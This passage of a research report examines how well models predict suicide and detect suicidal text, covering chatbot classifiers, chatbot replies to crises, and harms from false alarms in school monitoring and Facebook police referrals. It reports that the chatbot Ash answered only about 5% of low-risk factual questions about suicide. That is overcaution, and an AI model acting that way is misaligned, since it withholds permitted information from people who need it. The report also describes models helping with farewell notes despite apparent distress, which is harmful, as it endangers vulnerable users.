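| 1 month | 220 | 0.39% | 260 |
| 3 months | 135 | 0.82% | 120 |
| 6 months | | 1.6% | 60 |
| 1 year | 77 | | |

The two sets of false alarms are similar because the veterans' model had a higher LR+ but fewer of the veterans died by suicide, and these differences roughly cancel out. The model's LR+ works out at between 7 and 9 in all four windows and was no higher in the first week than over six months, so a fixed LR+ was a fair assumption, at least for this model.

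Even these PPVs may be too high. Yang and colleagues report that the top 20% of scores included 91% of the suicides within 180 days. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.83, but they report 0.64 for the same window. If 0.64 is right, the model probably found fewer of the deaths than the table shows.

### Free text and language models

Clinical notes describe things that billing codes miss, such as isolation or the loss of a home. Yang and colleagues used software to extract eleven such factors from veterans' notes. Adding these factors to a model that already used the coded data raised the AUROC only from 0.629 to 0.640.

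*Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) used language models to convert whole notes into numbers, then trained a classifier on them. The study compared 4,584 veterans who died by suicide with 22,657 controls whom the veterans' health system's existing model had rated at similar risk. The best AUROC was 0.644 with language-model features alone and 0.748 when structured data such as diagnoses and prescriptions were added. This was a hard test because, with risk scores already matched, the notes could help only by adding information that the existing model lacked. The study cannot give a real-world PPV because it used a case-control design.

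Language models may still be able to find a strong warning in the notes despite this result. Levy and colleagues used three older models without training them further on veterans' records. They also removed every note from the six days before death to keep the models from learning from crisis documentation. That was sensible, but it excluded the days when a short-lived signal would be most likely to appear.

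Using the same records in more elaborate ways has not helped much either. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed and colleagues gave their models detailed information about the timing of events in patients' histories, but prediction did not improve.

### Phones, wristbands and repeated questions

Phones can record daily changes, so they seem better suited to detecting short-lived signals. *One-Week Suicide Risk Prediction Using Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring* (Barrigon, Romero-Medrano and colleagues, 2023) followed 225 patients in Madrid with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. An app learned each patient's routine from movement, time at home and phone use, then looked for abrupt changes. These changes predicted a suicide attempt or an emergency department visit for psychiatric care in the following week with an AUROC of 0.78. Of the 32 events, 14 were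 emergency visits. The study gives no PPV, but its figures imply that about 0.7% of patients had an event in a given week. At that rate, an LR+ of 10 would give a PPV of about 7%.

*Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts* (Auerbach, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) reported a weaker result from 186 high-risk adolescents over six months. When a participant's time at home rose one standard deviation above their own average, the odds of a suicidal event in the following week doubled. These events included attempts, aborted attempts, emergency visits and hospital admissions. Even then, the estimated weekly risk stayed below 1%. The AUROC was 0.64, and its confidence interval extended down to chance (0.50).

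What people see and type on their phones may be more informative than where they go. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models trained on screenshots taken every five seconds while 70 adults used their phones. The models processed images and text to predict whether a participant would report suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire within the next two hours. The AUROC was 0.83 when the models had already learned from a participant's earlier data, but about 0.50 for people they had never seen. Part of the 0.83 may come from learning which participants usually report such thoughts, rather than when they have them. Jacobucci and colleagues therefore suggest starting new patients with a simple word-based screen, which had an AUROC of 0.62, and then moving to personalised monitoring.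 No participant attempted suicide during the study, so it could not test whether the models would predict attempts.

Asking people directly predicts suicidal thoughts better than some sensors do. In *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing*, Czyz, King and colleagues (2023) sent 102 young adults four short surveys a day for eight weeks after an emergency visit and had them wear a sensor wristband. The survey answers predicted next-day suicidal thoughts well, but the wristband data predicted them poorly, even when combined with the survey answers.

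A useful warning sign also has to be uncommon outside a crisis. *In their own words* (2026) examined what five adolescents typed on their phones in the months around a hospital admission for a suicidal crisis. Four used more suicide-related language and expressed more negative feelings in the ten days before admission, but similar language appeared at other times. With only five participants, all of whom had a crisis, the study cannot show how often the same signs would cause false alarms in other teenagers.

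### Narrower groups and the best near-term results

Researchers can also raise the PPV without a better model by studying people at higher risk. But people in a narrow group already share some of the strongest risk factors, so those factors no longer help a model tell them apart. *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* (2023) reports that OxSATS had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 71% for suicide within six months at a 1% risk cut-off, which gives an LR+ of only 2.3. About 1% of these self-harm patients died by suicide within a year, so the six-month PPV would be roughly 2% at most.

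Suicide attempts are common enough in some groups to allow a much higher PPV. In *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues followed 602 depressed patients aged 15 to 24 in Guangzhou for 30 days, during which 5% attempted suicide. They trained a model on interviews, symptom scales and questions about self-harm from 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest. In the test group, 20% of flagged patients attempted suicide, compared with 3.6% of the others. This PPV is one of the highest from recent prospective data over such a short period, although the emergency-department model described earlier had a higher PPV in a group with a higher base rate.

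The 20% is very uncertain. It corresponds to three attempts among 15 flagged patients, so the true PPV could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. In the training data, 43% of the highest-scoring tenth had attempted suicide, and the drop to 20% suggests the model had partly fitted chance patterns. Sun and colleagues call their model a proof of concept and say it is not ready for clinical use.

A larger retrospective study, listed by Spittal and colleagues, gives a firmer estimate over a longer window. Swedish researchers tested a model by Chen's team (2020) on 108,276 records of young adults in psychiatric care. The model's PPV for suicide or self-harm within 90 days was 35%, with a base rate of 3.7% and an LR+ of 14. These results show that a PPV in the tens of percent is possible for non-fatal outcomes in high-risk groups, but none of them comes close to that for death within a week.

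### Is the limit structural?

Teismann and colleagues also describe limits on prediction that do not depend on the base rate. Between 50% and 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell anyone, and suicidal thoughts can change quickly in intensity. Some people move rapidly from a decision to an attempt, and 11% to 17% of those who have attempted suicide report having had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. An assessment cannot detect a decision that a person has not yet made. These limits are a stronger argument than the low base rate, because they give a reason to expect that the LR+ itself will stay limited.

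Others think models can be useful without identifying exactly who will die. Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, consider the common objections that a low PPV exposes many patients to needless intrusion or coercion and that low sensitivity falsely reassures clinicians about everyone else. They respond by asking whether clinical evaluations are any more accurate. According to Balbuena, Baetz and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying long-term and imminent suicide predictors*, Simon and colleagues have also rejected the view that prediction is nearly worthless, claiming that their model has better predictive value than models for breast cancer. However, Balbuena and colleagues obtained PPVs close to zero in their own study, which used hospital records from Saskatoon in six-month intervals.

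The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Teismann and colleagues accept that machine learning may help identify higher-risk groups for preventive help. Shortreed and colleagues accept that a low PPV rules out relying on models for involuntary psychiatric holds, but they defend using models to guide low-risk interventions. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic model in which using OxMIS in England, with extra care for patients above a 1% risk, saved money and slightly improved health.

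Still, nobody has shown that the problem is "structural". The base rate determines the LR+ a model needs, but it does not prevent a model from reaching it. Nobody has properly tested whether signals from the last few days would be enough, partly because the test would need so many patients. At a weekly risk of 0.06%, researchers would need to follow about 83,000 newly discharged patients to observe 50 suicides in the first week, and the phone studies above had at most 225 participants. *Deep phenotyping of suicidal ideation after discharge from psychiatric inpatient care* (2026) describes a study that will combine phone data, repeated questionnaires and biological measures, but its main outcome is suicidal thoughts. Attempts would be a more practical target than deaths because, at the rate Sun and colleagues observed, 1,000 patients would be enough to record about 50 attempts in a month.

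## Is recognising suicidal thoughts in a chat easier than predicting suicide?

Recognising suicidal thoughts is much easier than predicting suicide, because the thoughts are already expressed in the text and are far more common than deaths by suicide. In several recent tests, classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories) had a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) above 100 for such text, more than ten times that of the models that predict suicide from health records. But a correct flag shows only that a person has written about suicide, and does not establish that they are about to die.

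### How the monitoring works

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, the company that employs most of them. Slingshot trained the chatbot to recognise risk and direct users to a crisis line. A separate classifier also reads users' messages, but not the chatbot's replies. Its first stage flags messages broadly, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards those that look harmless. If this second stage confirms a risk, the app monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns and shows a banner with crisis resources, which is a level 1 autonomous intervention.

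A classifier that reads messages one at a time can miss meaning that depends on earlier ones. One user of the chatbot Ash had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later sent messages written only in this code, the classifier did not flag them, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry such context from one conversation to the next by recording earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In internal tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the company's updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The summaries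 scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make a harmless later question look suspicious. OpenAI found no loss of quality in everyday chats, but it does not report a false-positive rate.

Escalation rules then determine what happens after a flag. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), ChatGPT reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models, a level 2 intervention. Trusted Contact can also alert someone the user has named.

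### One million users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the first group at 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put it at 1.35 million, based on a newer total of 900 million.

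OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot. A detector with a specificity of 99.9% would flag 0.1% of users even if nobody had written about suicide, which is two-thirds of the 0.15% it is supposed to measure. The company also says that finding a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives. It does not give its detector's sensitivity or specificity.

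Any example therefore has to assume the accuracy values, and the three used here do not describe any company's system. Suppose a chatbot has one million weekly users, of whom 1,500 express suicidal planning or intent, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 95%. The table compares two possible specificities.

| Users in one week | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 1,425 | 1,425 |
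| False flags | 9,985 | 999 |
| Missed cases | 75 | 75 |
| PPV for expressed planning or intent | 12.5% | 59% |

Even the lower PPV is almost three times the 4.3% in the example of discharged psychiatric patients, although that figure covered a year and a group at far higher risk. But with 800 million weekly users, a specificity of 99% would still produce about 8 million false flags every week.

These specificities apply to a user's whole week, so a classifier that checks each message separately needs a much higher specificity per message. At 99.9% per message, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping that weekly chance at 0.1% would require a specificity of about 99.998% per message. In practice, errors probably cluster among people who often write about dark subjects, so fewer users would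 receive a false flag, but some would receive many.

### From expressed planning to death within a week

A true flag in this example identifies someone who has written about planning or intending suicide. OpenAI gives no figures on what later happened to such users, so their risk has to be assumed. A deliberately high assumption is that 0.06% die by suicide within a week, the rate among patients newly discharged from psychiatric hospital. The CDC figures quoted earlier suggest a weekly risk of less than 0.01% for people with serious thoughts of suicide, though the risk is probably higher for those with plans.

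At a rate of 0.06%, fewer than one of the 1,425 correctly flagged users would die by suicide within the week. The PPV for death in that week would be about one in 13,000 at 99% specificity and one in 2,800 at 99.9%. A perfect classifier that flagged all 1,500 users and nobody else would reach only one in 1,700. Better reading of the text cannot raise the PPV beyond that, because even correctly flagged users rarely die by suicide within the week.

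The gap is narrower for suicide attempts over a year, since SAMHSA's figures imply that about one adult attempts suicide for every six who seriously think about it.

The PPV for detecting expressed planning is the relevant one when deciding whether to offer a crisis line, because anyone who writes about planning suicide may need one. A company that sends police because it believes a death is imminent is relying on the PPV for predicting suicide, which is much lower.

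### What the tests of classifiers found

Three recent studies give enough data to check the assumed accuracy.

Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to check 20,000 Ash conversations, from users who had consented to research, for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then read a random sample of 600 without seeing the model's results and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, a PPV of 55%. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%, and its PPV could plausibly be between 23% and 83%. The model was an auditing tool, separate from the live classifier, which missed 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury, although the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them.

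In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) tested two detection methods on what 22 young people had typed on their phones. Trained raters judged 749 of 171,468 entries to be suicide-related. GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, found 86% of them with a PPV of 36%. A list of words and phrases adapted to teenagers' language also found 86%, with a PPV of 57%.

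Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by Verily, the health company where most of them work. The filter is meant to detect any mental health crisis, including abuse and psychosis as well as suicide. They tested it on 1,800 messages that language models wrote for the test and 794 messages from a safety dataset published by NVIDIA. Clinicians labelled all the messages, and about half in each set were crises.

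| System and test | Base rate in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV in the test | PPV at a base rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash audit judge, conversations (Stamatis and colleagues) | 1% | 100% | 99.2% | 55% | 15% |
| GPT-4o mini, phone entries (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.44% | 86% | 99.3% | 36% | 16% |
| Teenage word list, phone entries (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.44% | 86% | 99.7% | 57% | 31% |
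| Verily filter, its own messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 50% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99% | 16% |
| Verily filter, NVIDIA messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 50% | 98.2% | 85.9% | 88% | 1% |

The last column applies each test's LR+ to OpenAI's base rate. The two specificities for phone entries follow from the reported sensitivities and PPVs. The comparison is rough because the tests counted conversations, entries or messages, while OpenAI counted users over a week, but most results are closer to the 12.5% in the worked example than to the 59%. In these studies, only OpenAI's general moderation model reached a specificity of 99.9%, on Verily's messages, and it missed 58% of the crises there. Some of those crises were of kinds it was not designed to find, but it also missed about a third of the messages about suicide.

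The Verily filter's PPV depends heavily on the non-crisis messages used to test it. In Verily's own dataset, these were about matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright. The NVIDIA messages were all related to mental health, which probably made the harmless ones harder to distinguish from crises. At a base rate of 0.5%, Nelson and colleagues project a PPV of 38% from the Verily data and 3.4% from the NVIDIA data. Although their employer makes the filter, they conclude that false alarms rule out fully autonomous use in low-prevalence settings.

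### What counts as a true case

In all three studies, a case is a text that readers judged to contain a crisis or suicide-related language. This standard is reasonable for detection, and people can apply it consistently. Clinicians who reviewed conversations flagged by the Ash judge agreed on 97% of them. But the label does not establish that the writer was suicidal, let alone that they later attempted suicide.

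Tests with invented users are further removed from outcomes. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used simulated conversations with ten user profiles, each assigned one of four levels of suicide risk in advance. Clinicians rated how the chatbots handled the conversations. A test like this can show whether a chatbot responds as clinicians think it should, but not whether it can predict suicide attempts, because the users aren't real.

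*Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, a review of 25 studies, describes strong results for recent models. Bloom and colleagues are more cautious about research on public posts because most social media datasets lack rigorous assessments of clinical outcomes. Their own study included such an assessment and found a weak link between language and suicidal history. The odds that the word list would flag an entry were about a third higher for adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than for those without one. This comparison covered only the participants' past and present, so it did not test whether the flags predicted later outcomes.

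### Jokes, research and fiction

Many false flags come from people who mention suicide for reasons other than being suicidal. In a study by Bloom and colleagues, research staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged from 208 adolescents. Only 53% were suicide-related. Of those, about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and 14.5% expressed the writer's own genuine, active and current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Other entries offered support to a friend, asked for help for someone else, referred to the past or used suicide as an insult.

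The word list's PPV falls from 53% to about 8% when the target is current, active, first-person suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This strict definition excludes passive wishes to be dead, which coders found in another 11% of the suicide-related entries. But a company that wants to alert someone about a user needs to know whose thoughts the message describes and whether they are current, and a teenager worried about a friend may use almost the same words as the friend.

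People probably joke about suicide less with a chatbot than with their friends, but they also use chatbots for research and fiction. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models 30 questions about suicide, including low-risk factual ones such as how many people die by suicide each year. OpenAI's GPT-5 models directly answered all of the lowest-risk questions, while Ash answered about 5%. The researchers accept that Ash's low rate may reflect either careful calibration or indiscriminate avoidance, but in both cases a student who wanted a statistic for an essay would be asked about their feelings instead.

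Fiction can also hide a real crisis. Axios' *Study* (2026) covers more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing and farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. A classifier that ignored fiction would miss these users, but flagging all dark fiction would produce many false positives among novelists.

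### What a classifier misses

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight older language models on 1,308 constructed cases and found that the models had particular trouble recognising suicidal thoughts that the user had not stated openly.

Long conversations are a problem for newer models too. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, at different points in psychotherapy and synthetic transcripts. They then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to classify the statements. In every model family, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, fell as the preceding conversation got longer, while the clinicians' average was 0.86 both at the start and after 200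 turns. Even so, eight of nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. The content of the conversation also affected the models' scores. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost accuracy in the therapy transcripts. Because F1 depends on the share of suicidal statements in the test, none of these scores gives a PPV for ordinary users.

No classifier can detect thoughts that a person never writes down, and more than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour tell nobody. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, combined 94 studies with more than a million participants. Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*, written by one of the researchers, reports that only 38% of those with such thoughts or behaviour in the past month had told anyone. Close to 60% of people who had died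 by suicide had no documented disclosure.

Individual surveys differ on how many people disclose suicidal thoughts. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 48% of 719 Dutch adults with suicidal thoughts in the past year had not disclosed them. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) found that 76% of 1,074 US adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone. The US survey covered people's whole lives, which gave them longer to tell someone and may partly explain the difference.

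If 40% to 50% of people with suicidal thoughts expressed them to a chatbot, a classifier that caught 95% of those expressions would find only 38% to 48% of the people affected. That is close to the 45% sensitivity of the models that predict suicide from health records, although the classifier would be detecting suicidal thoughts rather than predicting suicide.

However, what people tell other people may be a poor guide to what they tell software. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how serious her condition was. Her case shows that a chat can contain warnings that no clinician or relative has seen, though one case cannot show how common this is.

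### What chatbots do when they recognise a crisis

Recognising suicidal thoughts helps only if the chatbot then replies well, and chatbots have improved at the most basic part of a good reply, which is recommending outside help. Scienceline's *Chatbots created for mental health support are struggling to respond* (2026) describes research from August 2025 in which 29 chatbots, most intended for mental health care, responded inadequately when users showed suicidal behaviour. A year later, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reported 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general chatbots. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them.

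Every simulated user in that test had disclosed suicidal thoughts, so the result measures sensitivity. A chatbot that gave a crisis number to everyone would score 100%.

Clinicians do not always agree on what makes a good chatbot reply. When OpenAI asked experts to rate replies about suicide and other mental health topics, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. They were rating the chatbot's conduct, not judging whether the user was suicidal.

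Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tried to make the standard more specific in *DistressBench*. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Of 25 models, the median met 71% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88%. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis but only 46% of those for calming it.

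When a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it still left out at least one recommended resource or safety step 35% of the time. Of these incomplete replies, 18% offered no route to human help in the final message. Clinicians agreed least about the recognition criteria (75%), partly because the instructions did not specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could show understanding in other ways.

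The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested differed most after the user declined help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In each of the five product lines with two versions, the newer version stopped recommending it sooner. On average, the chatbots kept recommending help for only 1.3 more refusals when users stated an intent to act than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead.

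Nepal and colleagues do not claim that more persistence is always better. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help but rarely asked whether the user was safe after the conversation moved to another subject. The Claude models seldom mentioned outside help again after a user refused it, but they asked about safety in nearly every later reply. Across the study, the chatbots asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of the replies that urged them to seek help.

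## What do false alarms and missed cases cost?

Some false alarms have led to police visits and compulsory psychiatric examinations. Some of the best records of this come from American public schools, which have monitored students' computers for years and must release many of their documents on request.

### School monitoring software

School monitoring software scans what pupils write, search for and save on school accounts and devices, and alerts staff to signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) studied the websites of 14 companies that sell this software in the United States. Ten reported using AI to flag activity, but only six reported having a team of people review the flags. Twelve monitor pupils around the clock, and two say their staff may contact the police at their discretion.

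About 1,500 school districts use one of these products, Gaggle, to monitor some 6 million pupils. Gaggle's employees look at a screenshot of each flagged item and alert the school only if the problem might be serious (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*). Many false alarms still reach schools. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports on an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle brought to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them as non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. The alerts covered other concerns, such as nudity, as well as suicide, so the remaining third is not a PPV for suicidal thoughts.

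Other districts have recorded what happened after the alerts. The Baltimore figures below are for Beacon, a GoGuardian product that looks for signs of suicide and self-harm. Government Technology republished them from the Baltimore Sun in 2021.

| District and software | Period | Alerts | What followed, or what they concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas (Gaggle) | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds were non-issues | Lurye |
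| Polk County, Florida (Gaggle) | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary examinations | Lurye |
| Vancouver, Washington (Gaggle) | 1 year | Nearly 2,200 pupils flagged | About 10% of all pupils | Bryan and Lurye |
| Owasso, Oklahoma (Gaggle) | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide | Bryan and Lurye |
| Baltimore, Maryland (Beacon) | Part of 2021 | 786 | 12 police home visits; 9 pupils sent to an emergency room and 12 to a crisis centre | Government Technology |

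About one in seven of the Polk County alerts led to an involuntary mental health examination under Florida's Baker Act, which lets authorities order one for someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. In Baltimore, about one alert in 87 led to an emergency room visit. The two districts probably counted different things. Polk County's school safety programme received about 125 alerts a year in a district of more than 100,000 pupils, while Vancouver's software flagged one pupil in ten, so the Florida officers may have seen only the most serious cases. Nobody can say how many of the 72 examinations resulted from false alarms without knowing what they found. Sam Boyd, a civil rights lawyer whom Lurye quotes, says that many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

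Some schools respond to an alert with punishment. In Time, researchers from the think tank RAND describe a school that suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of sending the student to a counsellor. Lurye reports that police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that Gaggle had flagged. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl, who spent the night in a cell. The joke was about violence rather than suicide, but Gaggle scans for both. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended.

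The software has also found children who needed help. At least two of the nine Baltimore pupils who went to an emergency room had never had mental health care. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often had no idea their child was struggling. School staff and health care providers gave RAND similar examples, according to K-12 Dive. But RAND's 2023 report found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and Bryan and Lurye note that no independent research shows that monitoring measurably lowers student suicide rates. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, roughly the cost of one more counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, says that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few counsellors to answer them.

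### Police visits and Facebook's detection system

Schools have few staff to answer alerts at night and on weekends. In Baltimore in 2021, a school police dispatcher phoned the family and sent an officer if nobody picked up. The police chief said officers did not handcuff pupils or demand to enter homes, and had taken only one pupil to an emergency room, at the parents' request. A parents' representative objected that armed officers at the door look punitive. Since the 2024–25 school year, Baltimore City Public Schools has sent Beacon alerts to schools only on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m.

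The RAND researchers found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the local police at weekends and on holidays. If nobody reads such an alert before the police receive it, the alert is a level 5 autonomous intervention. Police contact after a flag does not seem unusual. WHYY's *School districts across Pa. are monitoring students online* cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. In the survey, 44% of teachers said police had contacted at least one student at their school over behaviour that monitoring software had flagged, though this includes flags unrelated to suicide.

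Facebook has run a much larger system since 2017. Its software scans posts, comments and live videos for suicidal thoughts, and trained staff decide whether to call emergency services, so the calls are not autonomous. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported more than 100 wellness checks (visits by responders to see whether someone is safe) in one month. In September 2018, Facebook (2018) put the total since launch at over 1,000. Two months later, the company's head of safety cited 3,500 reports in a year. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) equates that to about ten calls to emergency responders a day, not counting Europe or cases that other users reported. The totals of 1,000 and 3,500 are hard to reconcile unless Facebook changed what it was counting.

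The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) reports that Facebook did not track how these visits ended, for what it called privacy reasons. The newspaper obtained police reports on four cases, and Facebook's call clearly helped in only one. In that case, in South Carolina, Facebook gave officers the location of a man who was attempting suicide, which two other callers had been unable to do. In Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after another police department had raised the alarm, and the man had already died. In Georgia, police had already found the teenager Facebook called about, who survived. In Ohio, a woman told the officer that she was not suicidal, but he said she must go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody.

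Police in India report much better results. Meta's *Suicide prevention* says the system now covers Instagram as well as Facebook, and since 2022 Meta has shared high-risk cases with police in the state of Uttar Pradesh. According to the Indian news site BOOM, the police say they prevented 1,597 suicide attempts between January 2023 and November 2025. The Statesman reports that in one week the police received 14 alerts and counted 10 lives saved. Some of these visits may well have saved lives. But an officer who finds someone alive cannot know whether that person would otherwise have died, and most people who express suicidal thoughts do not attempt suicide soon afterwards.

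Mental health experts told The New York Times that Facebook's calls to the police could lead to arrests, shootings or even a suicide. Facebook did not track outcomes, so its programme provides no data on how often any of this happens, or whether the harm falls more heavily on Black or disabled people. Baltimore's figures did not include the pupils' race either. But the Center for Democracy and Technology says that monitoring disproportionately brings Black, Hispanic, LGBTQ and low-income students into contact with the police, partly because they are the most likely to use school computers at home. O'Daffer and colleagues also list higher false-positive rates for Black students and excessive discipline of disabled students as potential effects.

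Even a very rare harm would matter at the scale of a popular chatbot. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Sending police to one in a hundred of them would mean about 12,000 visits a week, about 170 times Facebook's rate in 2018. Suppose, for illustration, that officers killed or seriously injured someone in one visit out of 10,000. Facebook's 3,500 visits in a year would probably include no such case, but 12,000 visits a week would lead to about 62 a year.

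### Alert fatigue

People who receive mostly false alarms may start to ignore the true ones. None of the school districts above measured this directly, but some institutions have received more alerts than they could handle. WHYY cites reports that Gaggle sent thousands of false alerts to schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and that irrelevant alerts from a product called Social Sentinel overwhelmed some Texas universities and school districts, many of which stopped using it. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an anti-surveillance group, quotes a school administrator who tried self-harm notifications from the company Bark and said there were many alerts, all of them false positives. Critics of monitoring collected many of these examples, which are therefore weak evidence of how a typical school copes.

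Staff time is easier to estimate. Lawrence's officials dismissed about 800 incidents in ten months. If each took half an hour to look into, that was 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. The burden on one person can still be small. The Vancouver counsellor, for example, received only three or four alerts a month.

Parents can buy similar software, such as MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's phone. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed parents who used it in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*. The app's maker sets the suicide alerts to be very sensitive, so they also pick up slang and messages about other people. The parents had received an average of 15 suicide alerts since subscribing, and one had received 200. Even so, about 70% had opened the latest alert within five minutes. This is some evidence against alert fatigue, although parents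 who had stopped paying attention to the alerts were unlikely to answer the survey.

In the same survey, 217 of the 290 parents who completed most of the questions said they were at least a little concerned after reading the alert. An earlier screening question had excluded parents who were not concerned, so probably more than a quarter of all alerts cause no concern.

### Lost privacy and people who stop confiding

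Monitoring collects children's private writing, and schools do not always keep it safe. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents with the names left in. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria, in documents that Gaggle passed to school staff. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after an LGBTQ+ advocate told the board that a self-harm alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family.

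A group of students in Lawrence sued their school district in August 2025, alleging unconstitutional searches. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that a judge allowed the free speech and privacy claims to continue, even though the district had replaced Gaggle with a similar product. In July 2026, the judge ordered the district to pay $113,000 in legal costs in a dispute over student journalists' requests for records about the software, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Such records matter because the companies don't disclose their false-alert rates, as Lurye notes.

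The most serious hidden harm may be that people who need help stop writing about their distress. Half of the students in a 2022 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology said they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew someone was monitoring them. A student in Owasso told Bryan and Lurye that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor found Gaggle good at catching suicide and self-harm risk, but said students find a way around it once they know it is flagging them.

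People feared being reported before this software existed. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-injurious thoughts or behaviour had never told their parents, and fear of hospitalisation was one of the barriers to disclosure. That research does not establish how many stayed silent because of that fear. The survey of students is not specific to suicidal thoughts, and neither source covers chatbots.

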